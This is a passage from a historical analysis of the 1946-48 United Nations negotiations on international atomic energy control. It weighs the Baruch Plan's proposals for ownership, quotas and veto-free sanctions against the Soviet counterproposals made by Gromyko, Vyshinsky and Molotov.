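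Some of the ten disagreed with Washington. In 1946 French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to keep the Soviet Union in the negotiation by moving the talks away from the veto and towards technical questions, where they thought agreement more likely. Baruch's delegation kept pressing the veto issue anyway, and in December all three countries voted for the report. They differed with Washington over tactics and perhaps over more than that, but the Soviet government could not have planned its power supply around the hope that they would oppose Washington on an important decision.

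Vyshinsky, Molotov's deputy and later his successor, called the majority "obedient". But in the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *157th plenary meeting*, one of the majority's speakers said it should look for whatever was essential and legitimate in the minority's opinion and try to include that in its own text. He said the majority had accepted further talks with the Soviet Union at some risk to itself, but that success depended on Soviet willingness to subordinate national sovereignty. The majority would still have decided which Soviet interests were legitimate, which was exactly what Gromyko complained about.

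The count supports a narrower conclusion than Gromyko drew. It shows that the Soviet Union would have been in a small minority for as long as anyone in 1947 could foresee, but a standing majority of states friendly to the United States did not amount to American ownership, and it might not last. The UN had 51 members at its foundation and 99 by the end of 1960, many of them former colonies with no particular loyalty to Washington. In 1971 the United States lost the vote over which government should hold China's seat. An authority with a board drawn from the whole UN might eventually have outvoted the Americans too. But in 1947 no Soviet official could sensibly have risked the country's atomic industry on that possibility.

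### Power stations in a planned economy

The Soviet state owned nearly all the country's industry and planned the output of coal, steel and electricity together in five-year plans. A large power station determined where planners could put smelters, railways and towns for years afterwards. A foreign board that decided whether to build the station would therefore be deciding part of the plan.

Electricity was also scarce. The Soviet Union generated about 43 billion kilowatt-hours in 1945, less than a fifth of American output, after the German invasion had wrecked many of its power stations. It had plenty of coal and large rivers, but they were often far from the people and factories that needed them, in a country nearly three times the size of the United States. Atomic fuel was appealing because it weighed almost nothing and could heat a town in the far north. The British physicist Patrick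 Blackett argued in 1948 that atomic power therefore mattered more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which had cheap coal and oil. Some Americans thought the military danger so great that the world might be better off without atomic power. The United States would have lost little by giving it up, and Soviet planners could fairly suspect that a board with an American majority would readily vote to do so.

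No country had an atomic power station in the late 1940s. The first to supply a public grid was a small Soviet plant at Obninsk, which opened in 1954. The authority therefore could not have deprived the Soviet economy of any atomic electricity when Gromyko was speaking. His economic objection concerned a future industry whose size everyone was guessing at. The reactors that promised power would also have made plutonium for bombs, so a government that wanted bombs had good reason to talk about electricity. But the treaty was meant to be permanent, so it was reasonable to ask how it would affect the industry twenty years later.

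### Spreading the plants, and the quotas

The consultants wanted the authority's plants spread among the nations for "strategic balance", a military safeguard that also limited economic growth. British atomic scientists who supported the consultants' report explained that if any nation seized its local plants, the others should still have "an overwhelming superiority" in making bomb material.

A little arithmetic shows what such a rule could do. Suppose that all other countries together must always have at least four times the capacity of any one country. Neither government proposed that figure, which serves only as an illustration. No country could then hold more than one fifth of the world's capacity:

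- If the rest of the world has 40 units of capacity, the Soviet Union may have 10.
- If Soviet planners want 15 units, the rest of the world must first have 60.
- If the United States and its friends decide that atomic power is not worth the trouble and stay at 40, the Soviet Union stays at 10, however short of electricity it is.

If the other countries combined must keep at least *k* times the capacity of any one country, no country's share can exceed 1/(1 + *k*). A stricter military safeguard means a higher *k*, which lowers this ceiling and makes each country's growth depend more on what its rivals choose to build.

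The rule would also have applied to the United States, and at first more harshly, since it had all the large plants. To comply with a four-to-one rule, the authority would have had to close some of them or build a great deal elsewhere. A Soviet economist might have found this attractive, because it implied a large construction programme outside the United States, some of it in the Soviet Union. But the authority's majority would have decided how fast to build, and the authority would have owned the plants.

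The majority responded by proposing quotas. The treaty would fix each country's share of dangerous plants and nuclear fuel stocks, so that the authority's board could not change the shares by a vote. This met the Soviet complaint better than any assurance of good will, because Moscow could refuse to sign if it disliked the quotas. But governments would have had to set them before anyone knew what an atomic power station cost. A quota that looked fair in 1948 could have become too restrictive by 1960, and the Soviet Union would have needed the other signatories' consent to change it.

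Vyshinsky also spoke in favour of quotas when the General Assembly met in Paris in the autumn of 1948, but he wanted them to replace international ownership. He proposed that countries keep ownership of their plants and share raw materials and atomic fuel fairly. He said that this "would permit us to escape from the deadlock". The majority understood quotas as a limit on how the international owner distributed its property.

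The idea of quotas got little further. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a draft directive from November 1948 instructing the Soviet delegation on the subject. According to the collection's summary, the Soviets held that a quota would be useless unless the powers also prohibited atomic weapons, and the British and Americans disagreed. Moscow was therefore prepared to discuss quotas only as part of a settlement that included the ban it had sought since June 1946, which returned the negotiators to their old argument about which agreement should come first.

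### Vyshinsky's three objections

Vyshinsky, who had made his name as the prosecutor in Stalin's show trials, argued against international ownership at the Paris session more systematically than Gromyko had. He separated the legal, economic and strategic objections.

His legal objection was that the plan was "designed to deny the sovereignty of States". This was accurate, since the consultants had openly intended to take mining and reactor-building away from governments. Hector McNeil, for Britain, did not dispute the loss. He said that international collaboration had always meant giving up some sovereign rights, and that if governments were going to object to that, "we might as well shut up shop". General Andrew McNaughton of Canada answered similarly. But Britain and Canada could expect to be in the majority, so they would give up less by submitting to a vote.

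On economics, Vyshinsky said that the control organ "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". McNaughton and McNeil replied that countries such as Canada and the United States would have the most to contribute, and that they still believed the full benefits of atomic energy would come only through international development. Canada was well placed to make this argument because it had large uranium deposits and would have handed them over. The reply is decent evidence that the majority did not see the plan as a way to hold other countries back. But Vyshinsky's claim was about what the authority could do, and the reply does not show that it could never have been used that way.

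His strategic objection was that the Soviet Union would have to tell the control organ where its heavy industry and arms factories were. UN inspectors would receive "a complete map of military objectives", and he assumed that whatever they learned would reach American commanders. The survey of raw materials already carried this risk, but ownership would have made it permanent, because the authority's engineers would have lived beside Soviet plants and known their power lines, rail links and suppliers. American air force planners were short of information about Soviet industry and relied heavily on German wartime photographs.

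A year later, on 23 November 1949, a delegate in New York answered the point about maps. According to the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), he said that American maps were accurate, apparently unlike Soviet ones, and that the United States had no desire to hide its towns. The reply was effective, but it also showed why the same inspection would disadvantage the Soviet Union more. The United States would have disclosed little that a visitor could not already buy in a shop, while the Soviet Union would have lost secrecy that protected it against an air force with atomic bombs.

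Like Vyshinsky, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, who led the Indian delegation, objected to international ownership. She proposed that the Assembly approve the majority's proposals "in substance" and leave the details open. India, she said, could not agree to international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil and other materials remained in private hands with no international control. She thought full inspection and control over production would be safe enough. India had large thorium deposits and no bomb project to conceal, which makes her a better witness on this question than any Soviet delegate. Her objection suggests that a poorer country could dislike the plan simply because it would lose control of a valuable resource.

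### The British scientists

In his March speech Gromyko quoted passages critical of the American plan from a statement that the Atomic Scientists' Association, a British body, had issued in January 1947. Criticism from these scientists was likely to get more attention in the West than a Soviet diplomat's charge that the plan was a bid for monopoly, because many of them had worked on the wartime bomb project, and some had worked in America.

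Gromyko quoted the association's criticism of the plan but left out its earlier acceptance of international ownership. The Spectator (1946) had reported in June 1946 that the association accepted the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which centred on such ownership. The scientists could have changed their minds by January, but their criticism of the plan as it then stood did not mean that they shared the Soviet government's complete rejection of international ownership.

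Other British statements from these years similarly combined support for control with unease about how the great powers were pursuing it. On 7 March 1947, two days after the speech, a separate committee of British atomic scientists and politicians asked Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, to raise the matter in Moscow with Stalin and George Marshall, the new American secretary of state. *Scientists Press For Agreement On Atom*, a Reuters report of the appeal, quotes its warning of "a desperate world situation" unless strict control came very soon. The committee thought international control was practicable and that only a few disputes still stood in the way.

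By July 1948 the council of the Atomic Scientists' Association no longer saw any prospect of an early agreement, according to the newspaper report *CONTROL OF ATOM BOMB*. It also did not believe that "the dominance of one side over the other" could bring a solution tolerable to the people of Britain and Western Europe. Gromyko could have cited this statement against American dominance, but he would have had to accept that it applied to Soviet dominance as well.

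### The American answer, and the case for ownership

Warren Austin, the American delegate, replied in the Security Council on 10 March. *U.S. REFUTES SOVIET ON ATOMIC ISSUE AND CARRIES U.N.O*, a press report from New York, describes him as hotly denying that the United States had sought an atomic monopoly. He pointed out that his country had taken the lead in proposing control and accused Gromyko of "defamation and innuendo". He said the Soviet plan would provoke an atomic arms race and might encourage war. The Council sent the whole problem back to the commission the same day.

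Austin was probably right about American intentions, at least those of the consultants. A government that wanted only to keep its monopoly could have said nothing and gone on making bombs. But Gromyko's argument applied even if every American involved was honest. If the authority owned the industry and the United States could usually find a majority on its board, the United States would have great influence over everyone else's atomic energy. Gromyko went beyond his evidence when he described this as a deliberate bid for world monopoly, and he made it easy for Austin to answer the insult.

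The commission's other members said that the plan was no longer simply American. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1947), which reprinted the first report, noted that the commission's working committee had submitted it. Soviet scientists had taken part in some of the work behind the report. In 1946 the commission's technical committee, which included a Soviet member, had reported without dissent that control was technically feasible. That finding did not commit anyone to ownership, but it meant that Moscow's objections were political and that its own experts had not found control impossible.

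In 1947 the Soviet Union gave up much of its chance to shape the details. That summer the commission's members drafted working papers on what the authority would own and do. According to The Press' *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL* (1947), the papers gave the authority all atomic ores and fuels and, "possibly", the dangerous production plants. Ownership of the plants, which mattered greatly to Soviet planners, was apparently still undecided in late August. Soviet delegates had refused to help write the papers because they were based on Baruch's plan. With two votes they could not have controlled the result, but some of the other ten members had sought a compromise the year before, and a Soviet draft on plants would at least have tested their willingness to reach one.

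The majority also stressed that ownership would bind the United States. Oak Ridge and Hanford would pass to the authority, and American companies could not mine uranium on their own account. The strongly nationalist Hearst newspapers called Baruch's proposal "An Abject Abandonment of U.S. Sovereignty", in language similar to Vyshinsky's. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 similarly made the federal government the owner of the country's fissionable material, on the view that it was too dangerous for private hands. The consultants were asking governments to accept ownership by an international body, much as American companies were about to accept ownership by Washington. However, American companies could at least help vote out the government that regulated them, while the Soviet Union had no comparable power over the authority.

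The case for international ownership rested on the consultants' belief that inspectors could not reliably police national plants. Part of the difficulty was measurement. If a national plant separated 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its accounts were accurate to one per cent, ten kilograms could go missing without anyone being able to prove it. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six. Under international ownership, the measurements would have been no more accurate, but the people making them would have had less reason to cheat. A government that wanted the ten kilograms would have had to corrupt the staff or seize the plant openly.

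Later practice gives Gromyko and Pandit some support. Governments never created an international owner, and according to a history note from the US Department of Energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency now uses the methods that the consultants rejected. The agency, which the Soviet Union joined at its start in 1957, checks accounts and visits plants that belong to states and companies. Its inspectors have caught some violations and missed others, including Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But the agency has never had to be as reliable as the authority the consultants wanted, because the nuclear powers kept their own bombs and could still deter anyone who held a few kilograms that inspectors had missed. In 1947 the Americans wanted a system reliable enough to let them destroy every bomb they had, and a one per cent error was too large for that.

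## Punishment without a veto

If inspectors found a hidden reactor, somebody would have had to decide how to respond. Baruch proposed swift punishment that no veto could block, and in the speech that Atomic Archive reproduces, he wanted the treaty to declare violations international crimes. Gromyko attacked this part of the plan five days later, before he had said much about the rest.

Most of the Americans behind the original plan had not wanted the clause either. According to a study for the US Congress from the early 1970s, held by GovInfo, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed sanctions when Baruch raised the idea, apparently because they thought it unworkable. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device. During the drafting, one member of the group had imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" seizing an atomic plant. The ruler would need about a year to make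 a bomb, during which other countries would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant.

Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and that the American people should know this. He consulted the military chiefs. Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Spaatz supported them. Truman approved the clause.

### One accused power, two procedures

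In his speech, Baruch listed the offences but did not say who would convict the offender. His delegation described more of the procedure in a memorandum that July. To see how it would have worked, suppose the treaty is in force and the authority's geologists come across an unlicensed plutonium reactor in the Urals. The Soviet government denies that the reactor breaks the treaty.

| Question | American proposals | Security Council's ordinary rules |
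|---|---|---|
| Has the Soviet Union broken the treaty? | The authority investigates and reaches a finding. | The control body reports, and the Council decides what to make of the report. |
| Is this a threat to peace? | The treaty has already answered, because unlicensed dangerous plants are on its list of serious violations. | The Council decides, and the Soviet Union can veto. |
| What is the penalty? | The Council decides on a response, guided by the penalties in the treaty. The Soviet Union has one vote in eleven. | The Council decides, and the Soviet Union can veto. |
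| Who carries it out? | Governments that have the means. | The same governments, if the Council gets that far. |
| What if the Council does nothing? | Other states may claim self-defence, perhaps under a wider definition of "armed attack". | Other states may treat the treaty as dead, and may fight in self-defence if somebody attacks them. |

The last row matters because Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building a reactor is not an armed attack. According to the GovInfo study, the American memorandum suggested that the treaty might extend the term to cover certain preliminary steps. Under the Charter alone, a Soviet veto would have left other countries without clear legal authority to use force between the discovery of the reactor and the first use of a bomb. Baruch's clause would have given them that authority.

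The proposal to punish violators without a veto had a legal weakness. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict, and amending it requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Without an amendment, the five could only promise in the atomic treaty not to veto punishment for violations. The Council would then have depended on a government accused of breaking the treaty to keep that promise.

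Under the same rules, the United States would have lost its veto if it had seized the plants at Hanford. But punishing it would have required seven votes on the Security Council, and it is hard to identify seven members that would have voted that way in 1946.

### The Soviet defence of unanimity

The proposals Gromyko made on 19 June 1946 included work on a system of sanctions against violators, but he said the same day that attempts to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations. The Spectator took the opposite view that week, arguing that an authority with positive control over atomic energy needed every state to surrender some sovereign rights, and noting that the Americans were offering to give up their own.

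On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American memorandum. According to Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Plan*, a newspaper report of the closed session, he argued that the Security Council already had all the powers it needed to control atomic energy and should take every final decision, so an independent agency was incompatible with the Charter. He would accept nothing that weakened the unanimity rule "in any degree".

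Gromyko also said that day that the states in which infringements occurred should punish them, according to Edward Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948). This was harder to defend. It might work for a smuggler or a dishonest plant manager, but everyone had in mind violations by a government, which would then have to punish itself.

He gave a better version of the argument in his speech of 5 March 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947). He agreed that violators must be punished and said that the Council should decide on the punishment under its own rules. He also reminded the Americans and the British that they had proposed the unanimity rule themselves.

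This was largely true. Roosevelt had proposed the voting formula that Churchill and Stalin accepted at Yalta in February 1945. American officials had tried hard to find a way for the Council to override a permanent member, but gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without American consent, and because they assumed Congress would never agree to it. Gromyko did not mention that at the Dumbarton Oaks talks in 1944, where he led the Soviet delegation, his government had wanted a wider veto than the one it got, covering even the peaceful settlement of a great power's own disputes.

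Gromyko's other argument was that exempting atomic energy from the veto would lead to further exemptions. According to the American memorandum, an exception for atomic energy alone, which states accepted freely, would leave the principle of unanimity intact. When the commission voted in December 1946, Gromyko called the veto proposals tantamount to a revision of the Charter, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations, reported that evening.

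He had some grounds for worry. During the atomic talks, the General Assembly was considering a resolution to investigate Soviet abuse of the veto. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whose history of the negotiations the GovInfo study draws on, thought Baruch's proposal was legally compatible with the Charter but contrary to its basic idea, the continued unity of the great powers. He believed it signaled to Moscow that the United States had decided to attack the foundations of the postwar settlement. In November 1950 the Assembly did get around the veto, by giving itself the power to recommend armed action if the Security Council could not agree.

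### A warrant for war

The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted at the UN, and the veto was the only thing in the UN's rules that stopped a majority friendly to Washington from authorising force against it. Baruch's clause would have removed that protection on the subject most likely to lead to a war.

The list of offences made matters worse because it included wilful interference with the authority's work. If inspectors asked to see an aircraft factory and local officials refused because it had nothing to do with uranium, the authority could call the refusal interference. The treaty would already have classed interference as a serious threat to peace, so if the dispute reached the Council, only the penalty would be left to decide, and seven votes would be enough to decide it.

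Baruch's private view gave this reading some support. According to a history quoted in the GovInfo study, he accepted that war, "the ultimate penalty", might be necessary. His team also expected the violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

In June 1950, the Security Council showed how fast it could act without a Soviet veto. The Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings when North Korea invaded the South. Two days later, the Council voted, with exactly the seven votes it needed, to recommend that members give South Korea military help. Baruch could have cited the vote as proof that quick enforcement was possible, but Gromyko could have cited it as proof that such enforcement would be used against Soviet allies.

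Still, the text allowed an attack only after a violation, not whenever a majority wanted one, and Moscow could refuse to sign the treaty if it objected to how violations and penalties were defined. The negotiating governments could have provided for cutting off a country's atomic fuel or trade, and reserved force for the seizure of a plant or the possession of a bomb. Soviet diplomats could have asked for a narrow definition of interference, or for a court to rule on disputed cases before the Council met. Such a treaty would still have exposed the Soviet Union to biased judges, but no longer to a penalty for almost any quarrel with an inspector.

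### "Paper talk"

Several of Baruch's critics in the West thought that the clause made little difference. John Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) records three hours of Acheson's views on the subject on 2 November 1946. Acheson said that no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law on states, and that no sanction was automatic. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the signatories would split almost at once into Soviet and American blocs of roughly equal power, and there would be war. He pointed out that this was already the case without a treaty. He called talk of enforcement "really paper talk" and said that by stressing it Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem.

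Acheson told Ross that the United States obviously had to set up an enforcement system but should not rely on it too heavily.

Wallace had made a similar point to Truman in a July letter, which UC San Diego (1946) reproduces. He argued that the veto was irrelevant once a treaty was in force. If a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and the violator would have nothing to veto. Walter Lippmann, an influential American newspaper columnist, also thought Baruch was mistaken. He had argued in an essay published that spring that punishing a state means making war on a whole people, and that international law should therefore reach individuals instead.

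General McNaughton of Canada, who supported most of the American plan, told the commission that sanctions against a great power would mean "absolute war", whether that power resisted by force or by veto. Baruch's associate Hancock questioned whether America would have the will to punish a violator, a problem that abolishing the veto could not have solved. After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April 1946, he noted that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had failed to prepare. He thought it would strain the "moral fibre of America" to make an atomic attack because some foreign country had broken the rules, and he called this the crux of the issue.

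Shils added that a Council without a veto might still hesitate. Its members could make deals with one another, and a violator could court or threaten undecided members while its engineers kept working. If the Council did vote for force, he thought the only gain would be that the war was fought in the UN's name, which he called a meagre advantage.

The critics were right about force, but Wallace underrated the legal limits on it. The Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority, so the other signatories would not have been as free to declare war as he supposed. A small country deciding whether to lend its airfields or stop its trade with the violator might have cared a good deal whether the Council had approved. The clause would have made a coalition easier to assemble, which is the best reason to think the Soviet Union had something to lose from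 it.

### Baruch's reply

Baruch told the commission that "simple renunciation" had failed before and no one would trust it again. His delegation argued in a memorandum that controls would be wholly ineffective if a state that had signed the treaty could veto their enforcement. Any other view, according to the text in Papers Past, would make the whole principle of the veto ridiculous. By late October, Baruch was saying publicly that the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included the veto, according to *United States' Stand* in Papers Past.

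Baruch also had to consider politics in Washington. The senators he briefed two days before his speech seemed to welcome the plan. Shils suggests that a large Soviet concession on the veto would have helped a treaty pass the Senate, since the United States was offering to give up its bombs in return.

In December Baruch proposed a compromise in which the treaty would name the violations that governments could foresee and define, and no veto would apply to those. The Council would keep its usual rules for anything less clear. This partly answered the objection about vague offences, but it did not impress the French and Canadian delegates, and it could not satisfy a government that opposed any loss of the veto. The majority still adopted a ban on vetoes over punishment at Baruch's insistence, according to a press report of 30 December in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

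### Without the clause

Some American officials had wanted to leave enforcement until later. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson in June to limit the talks to what an international authority would do, and said it was unwise to take up enforcement yet. Several friendly governments would also have preferred to wait. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, said on the day of the December vote that he had hoped a differently worded passage might win unanimous acceptance.

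But a unanimous report would not have been a treaty, and Gromyko's conduct two months later suggests that the clause was not the main obstacle. Shils recounts that on 18 February 1947 Gromyko proposed twelve amendments to the report. One removed the ban on the veto. The others kept the references to international management, and one of them called for an international body to inspect, supervise and manage existing plants as soon as a convention took effect. For about two weeks agreement looked closer than it had for months, but on 5 March Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

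Shils presumed that new instructions had arrived from Moscow. The Soviet Union had set out a version of the plan without Baruch's clause and then opposed that version. The Americans had not accepted the February amendments, so this did not really test how the Soviet Union would respond to a concession. But it is hard to see how conceding the veto would have answered the objection to foreign managers or settled when the United States would give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

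Shils doubted that conceding on the veto would have won Soviet agreement, but thought the United States should have done it anyway, to be sure of having tried. Bechhoefer complained that the no-veto clause had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the veto as a principle of the Charter, with some sympathy from other delegations. Without that argument, he would have had to explain much earlier what kind of control his government would accept in place of international management.

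## What the Soviet Union proposed instead

In June 1946 the Soviet government proposed a ban on atomic weapons with no inspectors to check it. It proposed an inspectorate in June 1947, and in the autumn of 1948 it offered to bring the ban and the inspections into force on the same day. Each change met part of a Western complaint, but each came after trust between the Soviet and American governments had declined further.

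### A ban with a three-month deadline

The prohibition convention that Gromyko presented on 19 June 1946 takes up three pages in the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Governments that joined would promise:

- never to use atomic weapons, whatever the circumstances;
- to forbid anyone to make or store them;
- to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force.

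A separate article gave governments six months to pass laws punishing violators severely. Some accounts mistake this for the deadline for destroying the bombs.

Those national laws were the convention's only means of enforcement. It described a breach as a very grave international crime against humanity, but set up no inspectorate or court. In his 1986 article *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who had advised his country's delegation to the commission, described the result as "the very opposite of international inspection", since each state would have watched over itself.

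Gromyko rejected this reading on 31 July. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he told a closed committee that the Security Council could also act against a violator and impose sanctions if necessary. He did not explain how the Council would learn of a violation, and any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly overemphasized inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

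The convention would have taken effect once the Security Council approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, ratified it. The United States could therefore have kept its bombs by declining to ratify. The draft also did not restrict atomic industry, so a government could have gone on mining uranium and making plutonium as long as it did not turn either into a weapon. The draft did not define an unfinished weapon.

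Soviet diplomats compared their convention to the existing ban on poison gas, but the comparison helped their case less than they supposed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas but not its possession, and the main powers in Europe held large stocks throughout the Second World War. They probably did not use gas against each other in large part because they feared retaliation. Under the Soviet convention, a state that complied would have had no atomic weapons to retaliate with.

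### Smith's telegram

Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the draft a "thoroughly disingenuous proposition" in a telegram to Washington on 26 June 1946 (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He said it tended to give the Soviet Union moral leadership on atomic weapons and to obscure the basic issue of inspection.

Smith doubted that a logical refutation would be enough. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss the control of all weapons, provided the talks led to "unhampered inspection" of military establishments and arms production. He would welcome Soviet acceptance, and he thought a refusal would show the world what Moscow's proposals were worth. He added that Washington should make the offer only if it could do so sincerely. Llewellyn Thompson, head of the State Department's Eastern European division, agreed about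 inspection but warned that bringing in other weapons might obscure the issue further.

Smith offered no evidence about what the Soviet government intended, and an ambassador in Stalin's Moscow could hardly have had much. His objection to the text is valid without it, because if the United States had ratified the convention, it would have had three months to destroy all its bombs and would then have had to trust the Soviet Union to comply.

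The American delegation in New York was apparently more polite. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from late July, the delegation saw no difference in principle between the two plans and considered outlawing atomic weapons most important. The plans did share that aim, but this view left aside the dispute over how to achieve it.

### Molotov's speech and the December compromise

Four months later Molotov himself widened the subject to all weapons, but without the inspection that Smith had wanted. In his speech of 29 October, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), he accused the Baruch Plan of "a certain amount of egoism" and said it gave control an international appearance while protecting the American monopoly. He thought the monopoly could not last, because "science and scientists cannot be shut up in a box", and he warned that a country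 using atomic bombs might meet atomic bombs "and something else" in return. The Soviet atomic programme was further along than most of his listeners knew. Goldschmidt dates the start of the first Soviet reactor to Christmas Eve 1946, eight weeks after the speech.

Molotov then asked the Assembly to adopt four points:

1. The Assembly would declare a general reduction of armaments necessary.
2. The primary objective would be to prohibit the production and use of atomic energy for military purposes.
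3. The Security Council would put both into practice.
4. All governments would help the Council.

None of the four mentioned inspection. Molotov argued that governments could have a "free and fruitful examination" of control only after they had adopted the ban. Austin answered the next day. According to *Armaments Reduction Supported*, a report by the New Zealand press agency NZPA, he endorsed the call for immediate action on disarmament and asked for effective safeguards.

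In December 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union reached a rare agreement on a text. The drafting history in the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the General Regulation and Reduction of Armaments* (1946) shows that Molotov conceded a good deal on form. On 4 December he accepted an American draft as the basis for discussion and said he would drop his own wording if the committee adopted his amendments. Twenty states worked on the resolution, the full committee adopted it by acclamation on 13 December, and the Assembly passed it the next day. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov mainly wanted to add urgency to the passage on eliminating atomic weapons, and the resolution included most of the wording he proposed.

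The Americans could cite the resolution's statement that practical safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", were essential to disarmament, while the Soviets could cite its placement of the control system "within the framework of the Security Council", where they had a veto. But the resolution also provided that the control organs would take their powers from the treaties that set them up, which the Americans could read as freeing those organs from the veto. The treaties were to cover both prohibition and control, but the resolution did not specify which should take effect first.

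Delegates could vote unanimously for the resolution because it left their main disputes unresolved. Sixteen days later the Soviet Union abstained on the commission's first report. According to the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948), the Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, was still citing the resolution that year against the majority plan, which he said would put control outside the Security Council.

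### What the inspectors of June 1947 could see

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko gave the UN Atomic Energy Commission a plan for control to go with the ban. It proposed an International Control Commission made up of the same states, with its own rules of procedure and an internationally recruited staff of inspectors. Mines and plants would stay in national hands.

The inspectors would have had access to any facility that mined atomic raw materials, made or stored atomic materials, or produced atomic energy. They could check its accounts, weigh and analyse its stocks, study its operations as far as control required, and demand explanations from its government. Inspection would have covered the whole industry at once, from the mines onward. The Control Commission could also set technical rules for tracking material. It could do research on peaceful uses but not on weapons, whereas the authority in the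 American plan was to study both.

The text provided for inspections "periodically", which could have meant every week or every five years. In August Sir Alexander Cadogan sent Gromyko written questions about this and other points. NZPA-Reuter's *Atomic Weapon Control* summarises the answers, which Gromyko gave in early September. He wrote that inspections need not follow a fixed timetable and that the Control Commission would decide on them as the need arose. But inspectors could not stay at a plant permanently. Goldschmidt quotes him as explaining that continuous inspection "would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management".

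This limit weakened the plan most at important sites such as plutonium separation plants, where managers could have diverted material and falsified the records between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency later kept inspectors at some large separation plants around the clock without running the plants, so the distinction between watching a plant and running it was less sharp than Gromyko made it.

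The Soviet plan was more generous about decision-making than its reputation suggests. The UN Atomic Energy Commission decided by majority vote, and a Control Commission with the same members and voting rule could have sent inspectors into a Soviet plant over Soviet objections. Dmitri Manuilsky told the Assembly in November 1948 that no power could use the veto to stop control measures once the Control Commission existed. But he also said that the Security Council would draw up the principles governing its work, according to the UN General Assembly's record, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed those principles. The 1947 text had let the Control Commission write its own rules of procedure, so a careful negotiator would have wanted the Security Council's role settled in writing.

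The weakest part of the Soviet plan was its treatment of undeclared plants. Inspectors could make "special investigations" if they suspected a breach of the ban. Asked what would count as reasonable grounds, Gromyko listed reports from governments and the Control Commission's conclusions, which it might base on inspectors' reports or on a gap between the fuel in stock and the fuel in the accounts. All of these could reveal theft from a known plant, but a secret mine supplying a secret plant would have left no gap in the accounts. The plan gave inspectors no right to survey a country for uranium or to search without a prior suspicion, and foreign governments knew too little about the Soviet interior to supply many useful tips.

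If a government refused entry, the Control Commission could make a recommendation to the Security Council. Gromyko confirmed that the veto would apply there even to minor sanctions.

### The Soviet test applied to the Soviet plan

The next table applies the Soviet complaint about staging to the Soviet offers of 1946 and 1947. It assumes that both governments keep their promises. Gromyko told Cadogan that the control treaty would follow the ban.

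| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Where each stands if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban enters into force | Stops making bombs | Promises not to make any | The United States still has its stockpile but must destroy it by a fixed date. |
| Three months later | Has destroyed its bombs and keeps its plants, nuclear material and engineers | Keeps its reactors, its research and its secrecy | The Soviet Union has the larger army and faces no atomic threat. The United States could rebuild its bombs sooner than anyone else. |
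| Governments negotiate control | Has no bombs left to bargain with | Has what it most wanted and can argue over every clause | A ban exists with nobody to check it. |
| Inspectors begin work | Opens its mines and plants to periodic visits | Opens its known mines and plants to the same visits | Both have a peaceful industry, the American one much larger. Neither can be sure that the other has no hidden plant. |

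Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have carried most of the risk in the second and third stages, much as the Soviet Union would have during the American plan's ore survey. The United States would have given up its main asset, the bomb, within three months, while Soviet disclosures had no deadline. After the bombs were gone, Moscow would have had little reason to accept strict inspection.

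If the ban had come into force on 1 July 1947, the United States would have destroyed its stockpile of about thirteen bombs by 1 October. The Soviet Union could have gone on running reactors and storing plutonium, since neither a reactor nor plutonium was a weapon. By the summer of 1949 it might have had enough plutonium for its first bomb without breaking the convention.

Hanford could have done the same on a larger scale, so the ban would not have removed the American lead. The draft also provided no inspectors to watch the Americans destroy their bombs, so Soviet officials would have had to trust them. Goldschmidt thought the stock was then so small that Washington could not have hidden a significant number. He slightly understated the risk, since three hidden bombs out of thirteen would have given their owner a monopoly. But such a secret was harder to keep in Washington, where Congress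 and the newspapers asked questions, than in Moscow, which explains much of why Americans thought an unverified ban one-sided even though its terms were the same for both countries.

### Why the majority rejected the 1947 text

The commission spent only a few meetings on the Soviet proposals. Gromyko's answers to Cadogan arrived when the commission's second report was almost finished, and nobody expected them to affect it. Goldschmidt took the plan more seriously than most of his colleagues did. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to Paris that the chances of agreement had risen "from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty" and that the plan deserved serious study. He still did not expect an agreement, and he thought the proposals would have had great influence if they had come a year earlier.

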